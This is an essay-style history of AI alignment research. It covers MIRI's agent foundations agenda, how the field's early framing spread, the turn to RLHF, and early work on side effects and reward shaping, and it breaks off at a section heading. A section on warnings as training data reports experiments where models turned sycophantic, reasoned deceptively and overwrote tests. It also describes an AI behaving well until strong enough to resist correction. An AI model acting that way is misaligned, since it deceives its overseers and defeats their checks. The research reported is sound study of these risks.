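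The founders' skills and tastes also seem to have mattered. The agenda favoured problems on which people could make immediate progress without a working AI, which in practice meant problems for logicians and philosophers. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI theory, and that a more intuitive list might have emphasized constraining AI or teaching it values. An early research associate later said he had joined the institute hoping to do the mathematics of decision theory.

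The best evidence is Demski and Garrabrant's statement that their list overlaps with the 2014 agenda because MIRI had produced both by asking which aspects of real-world optimization seemed most confusing. The 2014 agenda had presented its problems as ones whose answers would be useful for aligning AI. By 2019, Demski and Garrabrant presented nearly the same problems as an intellectual puzzle, and compared their work to science and other alignment research to engineering. They still expected their work to help with alignment, but said that they were not linking each problem directly to a particular failure and were "certainly not" imagining AI systems written in formal logic.

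When the official reason for a list changes and the list stays much the same, the reason probably did not determine its contents. The premises explain fairly well why the founders wanted a theory before anyone built the system, but much less well why the theory was about self-reference and proof. People who accepted the same premises could have concentrated on how learned behaviour generalizes, which is also a theoretical question and matters just as much if there is only one attempt.

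A theory of how to design an agent is also most useful to those who expect to design one. Wei Dai, an early contributor to decision theory who has since listed several such founder effects, recalls that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a self-improving friendly AI itself, with a small team. Other participants doubt that this summary is fair. If it is, the agenda made more sense for MIRI than it would for people trying to align neural networks that other companies had trained.

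### Changes of course

MIRI responded to the rise of machine learning in 2016 by adopting a second agenda alongside its first. Jessica Taylor, who had designed the quantilizer, led the new agenda. Taylor (2016) described eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems, many of which already interested mainstream researchers. Some concerned how to specify what people want, and others how to limit the damage if the specification is slightly wrong, for example by avoiding large side effects. But Taylor left MIRI in 2017, and the second agenda never replaced the first.

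MIRI then moved towards experiments. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) described new projects that used software to try to resolve the same kinds of confusion. Soares warned that anyone not excited by logical inductors probably would not be excited by the new work either. He and Yudkowsky later felt that their research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to make it MIRI's focus.

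In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development. The *May 2024 Newsletter* added that some of the staff had become more pessimistic because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed them more than they expected.

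MIRI (2024) then announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that the institute had eliminated the team. A reader of the MIRI newsletter asked why an organization that wanted a pause would stop sponsoring the kind of research a pause was supposed to leave time for.

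MIRI, the institute most attached to agent foundations, stopped the work because its leaders judged that AI was improving too fast for the theory to be finished in time. They never said the theory was wrong, and they still accepted most of the argument for it. The decision therefore isn't a clear case of evidence overturning a founding idea.

### The field's best science, or a detour?

In 2026 Richard Ngo, who began in AI safety as an engineer at DeepMind, revived the case for this work by arguing that agent foundations is the only branch of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific progress. He reasons that superintelligence may be very unlike present AI, and that scientific theories like Newton's have the best record of holding far beyond the cases that inspired them. He thinks work that only improves current systems will probably affect the future mostly in unpredictable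 ways, including by speeding up AI. Ngo now works on agent foundations and acknowledges the conflict of interest, but he also says he was fairly dismissive of the field for his first five years in AI safety.

One of the early community's achievements that Ngo mentions is a 2013 paper by Christiano and colleagues on how a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. A logic professor told Ngo that the result was groundbreaking and belonged in every logic textbook. But one early contributor, who is credited with a main result in the work on cooperating programs, replied to Ngo that agent foundations is an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems people are now developing.

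Another critic doubted that intelligence has a simple theory, since it may just be complicated. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. These examples show that a subject can look messy and still have a simple theory, but not that this is likely, because they include only subjects where somebody found one.

The critics also disagreed with Ngo about whether theory or practice comes first. One pointed out that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics. Someone else replied that James Watt's improved engine relied on Joseph Black's research into heat. Both points are consistent with theory and engineering developing together, as the sceptical reader of MIRI's agenda had expected.

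The hardest question for Ngo is whether a deep theory of intelligence would help people build more powerful AI as much as it would help them align it. Soares and Fallenstein had conceded in 2014 that their research might make intelligent systems easier to design. Ngo says he has intuitions about why the theory would help alignment more, but accepts that he still has to fill this gap in his argument.

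His case is stronger as a criticism of other research than as a record of success. The theorems on logical induction and cooperating programs are sound, but companies have not adopted them for training or testing models. The idea that most clearly influenced later experiments, that training may produce an optimizer with its own objective, did not depend on them. However, very few people ever worked on this theory, so its limited results are weak evidence that it cannot succeed.

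### Work since 2024

A few people continue the research outside MIRI. Demski still works on agents that can trust their successors. In a comment on his call for help, *Seeking Collaborators*, one researcher suggested keeping the top level of an AI's learning algorithm fixed, so that the AI could become very powerful without having to approve changes to all of itself. The Löbian obstacle might then matter much less.

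*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, working notes that extend a 2025 result, drops the assumption that an agent knows exactly what its future self will consider the best action. If the agent's prediction is slightly wrong, the error carries over to the final result without growing, so the agent can rule out that rewriting itself would be better by more than that error. However, it needs the error to shrink to zero as it learns.

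Computer scientists who study programming languages have had similar ideas. In 2026, Nada Amin of Harvard proposed in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with each change. She thinks the idea is worth revisiting because of progress in verification and language models. A separate checker can examine each proof, so a program does not have to trust its own logic in general.

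AI companies' models already help to build their successors, so the question of whether an AI will pass on the goals people gave it is less remote than in 2014. But the Löbian obstacle, the agenda's hardest problem, arises only after agent A has read B's code and proved how B makes decisions. When B is a neural network with billions of learned parameters, neither the older model nor the developers can do that.

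## How the early framing was passed on, and how far it lasted

MIRI's agent foundations team left the institute in 2024, but by then the early framing no longer depended on MIRI. For two decades newcomers had met it in essays, books, courses and job advertisements, and some had gone on to teach it. This shows that early work influenced later work. Lock-in, as happened with the QWERTY keyboard, would also require each person who adopted the framing to make it more attractive to the next.

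### Vocabulary, forums and a book

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, and four colleagues published the most detailed study of how these ideas spread. Ahmed told the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*) that they started with grants from the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to AI safety until his company collapsed in November 2022. They then analysed four settings in which the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that these settings reinforce one another and sustain a community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a talk by Ahmed on a further study, based on interviews.

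The study started from one committed donor's grants, which tends to lead to the people closest to that donor's views, so it may overstate how unified the field is. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine neighbouring groups in depth, such as researchers on bias in AI. Every discipline has journals, prizes and career advice, and without a comparison we cannot tell whether AI safety's were unusually good at preserving the field's first ideas, so the study is most useful for suggesting where to look for evidence.

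The early framing was passed on most simply through its vocabulary. Terms like "corrigibility" and "instrumental convergence" each stand for a page of argument that colleagues already know, while someone who prefers other terms has to explain them every time. Richard Ngo, who has worked on safety at both DeepMind and OpenAI, describes the difficulty of communicating with researchers who think in different terms in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026). Machine learning researchers used to think of a system's goal as its reward function, so even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in plain English did not fit that view. Ngo wrote a paper to explain alignment concepts to them and now thinks it was worth much less than he had hoped.

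Forums pass on a style of argument as well as particular claims. On LessWrong, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and readers vote posts up or down. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of the site's discussions of AI risk, explains that a vote counts for more if the voter has already earned approval from others. Established members therefore have more influence over what everybody reads, much like the urn that adds another ball of the colour drawn. But votes are supposed to reward careful reasoning, so a well-argued attack on the founding framing can also earn them. Several of the objections to the orthogonality thesis appeared on LessWrong.

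Bostrom's *Superintelligence* collected the founders' arguments in one book. Ahmed found that it belonged to a small canon, together with books on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on threats to humanity's long-term future. Reading a shared canon lets people join the conversation, but the arguments in it stay as they were when the books were published. Someone who reads *Superintelligence* today gets the case for an explosive takeoff as it stood in 2014, which doesn't account for the decade of gradual progress that followed.

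### Courses, recruitment and money

An introductory course can change faster than a book. In 2021 Ngo designed one that student groups in many countries adopted. Its early versions assigned Bostrom's chapter on instrumental convergence near the beginning, but spent most of the remaining weeks on machine learning and covered agent foundations only briefly near the end. Students still learned the founders' reasons for worry first, but then studied different methods for addressing the problem. Finishing such a course made it easier to get into a research programme, so even people who doubted the material had a reason to learn it.

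Recruits gain friendships and careers along with ideas. Ahmed found that many had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics, and a few philosophy. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that members often said they did not agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Such members have a reason to stay whether or not the ideas are right.

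Researchers also tend to work with people who already share their concerns. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics or a mixture. It found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5 percent of papers provided more than 85 percent of the links between the two. However, 51 percent of researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both camps, so many of them have an interest in the other side's subjects. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's faults and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

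Funding was the most concentrated of the channels that passed the framing on. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of Karnofsky's GiveWell, increased its annual spending on technical safety from $1.2 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021. A 2026 genealogy of the field lists individual grants from all sources totalling about $764 million, of which $326 million went to building the field through fellowships, regranting funds and large government programmes. Some of this money reached people with no attachment to the framing. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX grants to buy time off from teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the grants.

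Yet the largest donor did not only fund people who repeated the founders' views. Karnofsky had criticized the Singularity Institute in 2012 for neglecting tool AI, and Open Philanthropy's biggest early grant was $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Ngo complains that the foundation pushed researchers to adopt the concepts of mainstream machine learning. A member of ACS, a small research group, gave an example of how incentives had shifted by 2023 against researchers who stayed close to the founders' interests. The group had several ideas for making language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their reasoning, but published none of them. It worked instead on the theory of agents made up of other agents, and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

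Of the six carriers, vocabulary and the book helped preserve the original framing, while courses and money spread the concern about AI but often replaced the ideas that had first come with it.

### Wei Dai's three founder effects

In 2025 Wei Dai, an early contributor to decision theory, listed three ways he thought Yudkowsky had done lasting harm to the field.

The first effect was the plan to build a friendly AI before somebody else builds an unfriendly one. The second was the belief that metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, was a solved problem. On this view, ethics and decision theory were still open, but researchers could postpone questions about values, so decision theory was the most urgent philosophical problem in AI safety. The third was the attitude that academic philosophers are bad at their jobs and that philosophical problems are not especially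 hard, so alignment researchers could solve them along the way. Dai compared AI companies with almost no professional philosophers on staff to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. He admitted that he had not argued hard enough against the second and third effects, partly because he had benefited from them. The community had treated his interest in decision theory as centrally important.

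Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, disputed all three points. She thought people should race to build a friendly AI, in the sense of working as fast as possible rather than trying to beat anyone, and should also try to ban unfriendly ones. In her view, academic philosophers had failed because they lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now supplied. She also thought it was a mistake to separate decision theory from the study of values, because a theory of agents has to explain both. Another participant replied that formal tools would remove whatever made people care about the philosophical questions, and that ethics has no correct answers. A third mostly agreed with Dai but thought it would be easier to teach philosophy to alignment researchers than to persuade established philosophers to change subject. He added that philosophical skill is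 harder for fellowship programmes to select for than engineering skill, because good philosophy takes much longer to recognize.

Of the three effects, only the emphasis on decision theory is clearly part of the founding framing as the 2014 agenda expressed it. The other two concern strategy and attitude, which people can absorb without noticing that they have accepted a claim. The plan to race is the best candidate for a founder effect in the biological sense. According to Dai, Yudkowsky is now trying hard to change it, so it has outlasted its founder's support. But companies also race because they expect to earn money from AI, and they would keep racing for that reason even if nobody remembered the original one.

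### A field that grew around its founders

The 2026 genealogy offers a rough test of lock-in. It sorts 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an organization, an important paper or a large grant, into 18 research directions. Foundations and strategy, a group that includes agent foundations, forecasting and broad thinking about humanity's future, fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent.

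The compiler warns that these counts reflect the events collected and do not measure how much happened in the world. Recent years are fuller partly because their primary sources were easy to find. The 67 percent in the first period is six of only nine events, and the 6 percent in the last is about five of at least 82. On these figures, foundational work stayed small but did not shrink much, while other kinds of work multiplied. The list also dates MIRI's founding to 2005, five years late, which is another reason to treat the early figures with caution.

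Under the simplest self-reinforcing process, the early majority would probably have lasted. In the Pólya urn, a colour that makes up two thirds of the balls after nine draws very rarely falls to 6 percent. The record looks more like Page's biased urn, in which one colour is added in ever larger batches. The corresponding growth came with deep learning, which gave researchers systems to experiment on and companies a reason to pay those researchers.

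### The turn to prosaic alignment

The people who redirected the field were already in or close to it. Paul Christiano had written for LessWrong since 2010 and had co-authored several papers on agent foundations. In 2016 he proposed studying prosaic AI, his term for advanced AI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If large neural networks trained with familiar methods might be enough to build such AI, researchers could start work on aligning them at once.

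Ngo (2026) recounts in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* that Christiano was arguing against two groups. One thought that nobody could do useful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. The other, which included people at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably hopeless and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Dario Amodei, who led the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and later co-founded Anthropic, pushed in a similar direction to Christiano. Around 2018 he wrote an unpublished document arguing that simply increasing the computing power behind neural networks would take AI much further.

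Around the same time, researchers proposed several ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Christiano's iterated amplification would combine many copies of a system that imitates a person, so that together they could solve problems no single person could. Geoffrey Irving suggested having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, and Jan Leike suggested training AI assistants to help people evaluate the work of other AIs. In practice, these researchers spent much of their time on a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers by how much people will like them, and the first model is trained to produce answers that score higher.

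The change of direction affected all four founding ideas. Christiano expected a slow takeoff rather than a fast one. Training on human preferences assumes that a system can learn much of what people want from examples, which makes the independence of intelligence and goals less important in practice. Proofs about ideal agents had no role in the daily work. Only the idea of the maximizer remained relevant, since RLHF trains a model to increase a number, and researchers soon found that too much of this training made the model's answers worse.

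Ngo calls this only a partial change of paradigm. He thinks Christiano predicted the technology well but set up a false choice between prosaic alignment and understanding intelligence. Someone could use a deep theory of agents to align a neural network that others built without one. If that is right, the field dropped part of the founding framing too quickly, which is the opposite of lock-in. But nobody has yet produced such a theory that developers could apply, so it is hard to say how much the field lost by this choice.

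### Did the words outlast the research?

A research agenda can disappear while its vocabulary and threat model survive. To find out whether this happened, one would take a single set of papers and posts spanning twenty years and record the terms each one uses, the kind of disaster it describes, and the research programme it belongs to. If the old terms kept appearing but with new definitions, only the vocabulary would have lasted. The threat model would have lasted too if the terms kept their meaning and writers still expected a sudden takeover by a single maximizer. The existing evidence covers parts of this.

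*From paperclips to bombs* measured how the picture of AI risk on LessWrong changed across 884 posts from the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A program compared each post with 32 typical sentences about "abstract" risk, such as machines that take the planet apart to make paperclips, and 32 about "tangible" risk, such as people using a chatbot to produce malware. The share of mainly tangible posts rose from 28.5 to 39.5 percent, so about three in five were still mainly about abstract risk. Most people who posted wrote about both, so the change did not come from one group replacing another.

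The program agreed with a human consensus on 85 percent of a 40-post sample, slightly more often than the human readers agreed with one another. Its two categories, autonomous superintelligence and human misuse, are a larger problem, because a post about a present-day model that deceives its developers fits neither very well. The study shows that the older picture persisted when people first encountered a capable chatbot. But it ends in 2023, before most of the experiments on such behaviour, so it cannot show whether people later linked that picture to different mechanisms.

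Definitions of the field changed slowly too. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that many researchers and organizations in the field still define their goal by catastrophic risks from future systems. This conflicts with the simple view that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety. The emphasis on catastrophe goes back to the founders, although anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely would share it.

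Ngo thinks alignment researchers' concepts prevailed over those of mainstream machine learning because they described language models better. He mentions inner alignment, mesa-optimizers, corrigibility and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. He recalls that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, moved to alignment research largely because he began to take situational awareness seriously. Machine learning researchers have since taken up the term, but Ngo thinks most of them would give confused answers if asked how such awareness might develop.

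But most of these successful words are younger than the founding framing. "Corrigibility" dates from MIRI's work in the mid-2010s, and "mesa-optimizer" and "inner alignment" from a 2019 paper about trained networks. The terms that lasted best came largely from people adapting the framing to machine learning. Ngo says that the idea of a persona, now one of the most useful for explaining language models, belongs to neither tradition. One commenter dismissed work on personas as stories that no evidence could refute. Another answered that the idea had helped guide research on emergent misalignment. Ngo now sees the same kind of danger in newer terms such as "scheming" and "P(doom)" (a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe), which he considers too vague to think with. A critic replied that researchers already distinguish many degrees and kinds of scheming.

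So the vocabulary outlasted the early agenda, but in an edited form. Some people in the field have also begun to revise the threat model in response to evidence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job the month before because he thought existing methods would be enough. These are only two people, and the article itself argues that the hardest problems remain, but Dalrymple's revision shows that such estimates can still change substantially.

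### The framing and the AI companies

The early framing of the alignment problem may have changed the technology it described, because people who had absorbed it went on to build AI.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and is now one of its sharpest critics, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all emerged directly from it. Torres also argued that almost nobody would now be talking about artificial general intelligence without the movement's belief that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. Good evidence supports the first claim. Shane Legg was an early reader of LessWrong and gave talks about the danger before he co-founded DeepMind, and the company met its first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI the next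 year. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in advanced AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

The second part is much less certain. Transformer points out that less than a decade ago, training a language model took only a handful of graphics processors, so a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT. The journalist Karen Hao has argued that only OpenAI, with its wealthy backers and unusual beliefs, could have produced the huge models that followed. Ngo disagrees, because computing power was becoming cheaper and somebody else would eventually have tried. The framing probably had more effect on when large language models arrived and who built them than on whether anyone built them. The effect on timing still matters a great deal, because it changes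 how long people have to prepare.

Ngo describes what happened inside the companies. At OpenAI, Amodei argued for larger language models partly because researchers needed systems that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. John Schulman presented WebGPT, which could look things up online and became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, as a way to make models more honest. At DeepMind, most of the few people who took general AI seriously wanted to train agents in virtual worlds, until Irving arrived from OpenAI and started the company's first large language model in 2020. Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to study alignment. In each case, researchers who wanted to make AI safe helped to make it more capable, and Ngo concludes that the distinction between safety and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

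Christiano has defended the work on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies that people rated the small model trained on human feedback above GPT-3. Another researcher told him that this comparison may overstate the benefit of RLHF, because the model was trained on the judgments of the same group of people who then rated it. In the discussion of an earlier instalment, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), one reader proposed a simpler explanation, that capabilities were easier to improve than alignment, so almost any attempt to work on both would have advanced capabilities more. Another thought the world was better off with Anthropic than with whatever company would have taken its place.

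Ngo's chronology is more reliable than his judgments of motive. He worked at two of the three companies and can point to published papers. But he says he doesn't take his former colleagues' stated reasons at face value, and some of his evidence comes from private conversations. He also says he was one of the people who avoided criticizing their employers.

The founders had pictured an agent that learns to pursue a goal, and DeepMind's agents in virtual worlds were closer to that picture than a chatbot is. Some alignment researchers favoured language models partly because they seemed safer than agents trained mainly on reward. If the chronology is right, these followers of the founders may have helped language models to prevail over such agents, and so made the founding framing a worse description of AI than it would otherwise have been. A poor fit between that framing and the systems of the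 early 2020s would then be weaker evidence against the founders than it looks.

### Warnings as training data

Language models learn from text that includes decades of writing about AIs that deceive people and seize power. In 2025 Alex Turner, who had earlier warned against assuming that AIs want reward, suggested that this writing might be self-fulfilling. If a model learns what an AI assistant is like from what people have written about AI, warnings could teach it to behave like the AIs they describe.

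Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic had tested a version of this in January 2025. They used a language model to write two sets of documents, one describing Claude as an AI that often engages in reward hacking and the other describing it as an AI that never does. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking. The researchers then continued training pretrained models on one set or the other. Models trained on the first set became more likely to flatter users and to reason deceptively, and on programming tasks they occasionally overwrote the tests meant to check their work. Further training of the kind that companies give their products removed the most serious behaviour but left some subtler effects.

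To study the question from the beginning of training, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying the amount of text about AI in the training data. They then gave the models scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI raised the rate to about 50 percent, while adding documents about AI that behaves well lowered it to 9 percent. Filtering out text about AI also lowered the rate, but by much less. Later training the models to be helpful assistants reduced these differences but did not remove them.

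In Tice's experiment, good examples had several times the effect of warnings. Guessing between two options gives 50 percent, so the ordinary model was already choosing almost at random, and the warnings made it only slightly worse. The models were also small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is not the same as acting over a long assignment. The results support Turner's suggestion in principle, but give no reason to think that the founders' essays are a major cause of misconduct in today's models.

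Even if the founders had written nothing, the training data would still contain such stories, including *Frankenstein*, *R.U.R.* and a century of films about murderous robots. The founders added a detailed account of how a clever AI would reason when it wants to avoid correction, including why it should behave well until it is strong enough to stop. Nobody has yet measured whether a model learns more from that reasoning than from the fiction. Developers can act on the largest effect Tice found without knowing the answer, because they can write more about AI that behaves well without removing any of the warnings.

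## What machine learning researchers worked out for themselves

Nearly everyone who brought the founders' framing into AI companies had read the founders. The best evidence of which parts of the alignment problem researchers would have found without them is therefore the work of AI researchers who ran into related problems for their own reasons. Their papers from the 1990s to about 2013 are the closest thing to a control group, though an imperfect one, since many AI researchers had read Asimov, and from 2014 many read Bostrom too.

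### Constraints on a planning program

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a program can avoid doing damage while it carries out an order. In one example, a construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90 percent deletes irreplaceable documents that have no backup.

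Weld and Etzioni, both at the University of Washington, worked on planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They added two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent from ever spoiling a particular thing, even if an order requires it. A "restore" constraint lets the agent disturb something temporarily if it tries to put it back at the end, though direct orders take priority over this constraint. For example, an agent that decompresses a file to print it should compress it again afterwards.

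Suppose the agent must not delete any file that isn't backed up on tape, and the planner considers deleting a paper to free space. Before adding this step to its plan, the planner checks each of the step's effects against every constraint and finds a conflict. It can then add an earlier step that copies the paper to tape, or look for space elsewhere. The check takes little computing time. The constraints forbid only new damage, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them all, which means they can never contradict one another.

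Weld and Etzioni decided against giving their agent a utility function, since finding the best plan can mean examining every possible plan. Their agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal within the constraints, which makes it a satisficer in Simon's sense. They chose this design to save computation and did not argue that maximizers are dangerous. Still, their paper shows that a discussion of AI safety in 1994 could start from an agent that was not a maximizer.

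The method works only if the agent knows the initial state of the world completely, nothing else changes that world, and every action has predictable effects. People also have to list what the agent should leave alone. Weld and Etzioni did not know how to limit the use of resources that a task legitimately consumes, like the eggs in an omelette. They guessed that users would find it "extremely annoying" if an agent tried to stop them from harming themselves.

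Weld and Etzioni's paper came six years before Yudkowsky founded his institute, so his framing did not influence it. Asimov did, and his first law supplied the title. The subtitle was "a call to arms", but few people took up the problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, credits the problem of side effects to a 2016 paper.

### The bicycle that went in circles

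Reinforcement learning starts from almost random behaviour, so a system may never reach a distant goal by luck and so never get a reward to learn from. Researchers therefore add smaller rewards along the way. They call this shaping, a term from behavioural psychology, where trainers reward an animal for each step towards a trick.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

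The next year Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, published a cure. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it arrives one step later.

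*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), includes a simple example without discounting (γ = 1). A bicycle is on a straight road where every step subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 100. The designer either adds 3 points for each step forward or gives successive places on the road potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9.

| | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back |
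|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 points for progress | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, the rider gains a point every time it goes forward and back. However large the prize at the goal, it can always get one more point by making another round trip first. With potentials, the rider loses 2 points on each round trip, the same as with no bonus. Potentials leave the total unchanged for a circle of any size, because the differences in potential cancel out when the rider returns to its starting point, like the climbs and descents of a round walk.

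With discounting, the extra rewards along any endless path from a state s₀ add up to −Φ(s₀). Every policy's score from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that any other kind of extra reward can make the wrong behaviour optimal in some environment. This explained several known problems that they called "bugs". Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe another, a soccer robot that kept touching the ball and never tried to score.

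Müller and Kudenko (2025) say that potential-based shaping is still common, and they found that adding a constant to the potential can make it more effective. But the theorem guarantees only that shaping won't change which policies are optimal under the designer's original reward. If a cleaning robot is originally rewarded for seeing no mess, it will still have an incentive to close its eyes after careful shaping.

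The bicycle experiment is strong evidence that people would have discovered the problem of misstated objectives without the founders. Randløv and Alstrøm were trying to speed up learning and had no interest in superintelligence. In the same period, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were still arguing about whether a superintelligence needed anyone to give it goals. Wiener's 1960 warning described the same kind of problem, but an engineer could find it without his warning by running a program and watching the bicycle ride in circles.

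### Learning the reward by watching

Shaping assumes that somebody has already written down a good reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took up the opposite task of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour, assuming that it acts optimally. They thought this could let a machine learn a skill from an expert whose aims are hard to put into a formula, and help scientists find out what a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimizing.

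The main difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does. The shaping theorem adds infinitely many more candidates, because a potential-based bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so an observer cannot tell whether it is there.

For some purposes this ambiguity doesn't matter. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave a method that performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, though it may never recover that standard. The ambiguity matters more when circumstances change. A driver who stops at every red light may care about other people or about fines, and her driving won't show which until she reaches a town without cameras. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends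 the shaping theorem to describe all the changes to a reward that preserve optimal behaviour. It also helps explain why observing someone in several tasks narrows down what their reward could be.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a related idea, that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Two groups with little contact had therefore concluded, within a few years of each other, that a machine should infer its goal from people. Ng and Russell wanted a practical way to specify difficult tasks, while Yudkowsky thought a goal written by hand would probably be fatal.

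### Risky experiments and unfamiliar inputs

A learning system has to try things out, and some mistakes are irreversible. A robot helicopter that explores at random will eventually fly into the ground. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) reviewed research on accidents and judged safe exploration, the problem of learning without such mistakes, to be arguably the most studied of the problems it covered. Engineers had tried accepting worse average performance to improve the worst case, practising in simulation, and keeping a system in situations it can recover from. A quadcopter far above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or a reliable program has time to take over. These methods grew out of reinforcement learning, robotics and control theory, where a bad experiment can destroy the machine.

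Statisticians had studied for even longer how a model behaves on data unlike its training data. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed a correction that weights each training example by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. Suppose night scenes make up a tenth of a system's training photographs but half of the photographs it will process in use. Each night photograph in the training set then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daytime one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The method assumes that the right answer for a given picture is the same in training and in use. It also becomes unreliable if the two sets of data differ too much, because a few rare examples then get very large weights. Amodei and colleagues worried most about systems that give wrong answers with high confidence, as speech recognizers had done with noisy recordings.

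In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a neural network mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different pictures. A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simple explanation, which was that the small changes add up. For example, a classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and add up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total would raise it by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and would typically move the total by about 0.1.

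The founding framing gave little reason to expect these adversarial examples. The founders mostly worried about a highly competent agent with the wrong goal, while Szegedy's networks classified ordinary pictures well but made absurd mistakes on almost identical ones. The discovery still mattered for alignment, because if a neural network learns to score another system's behaviour, that system may find actions that the network scores far too highly. Amodei and colleagues pointed this out in 2016, before companies used learned rewards to train language models.

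### Leading AI researchers consider the long term

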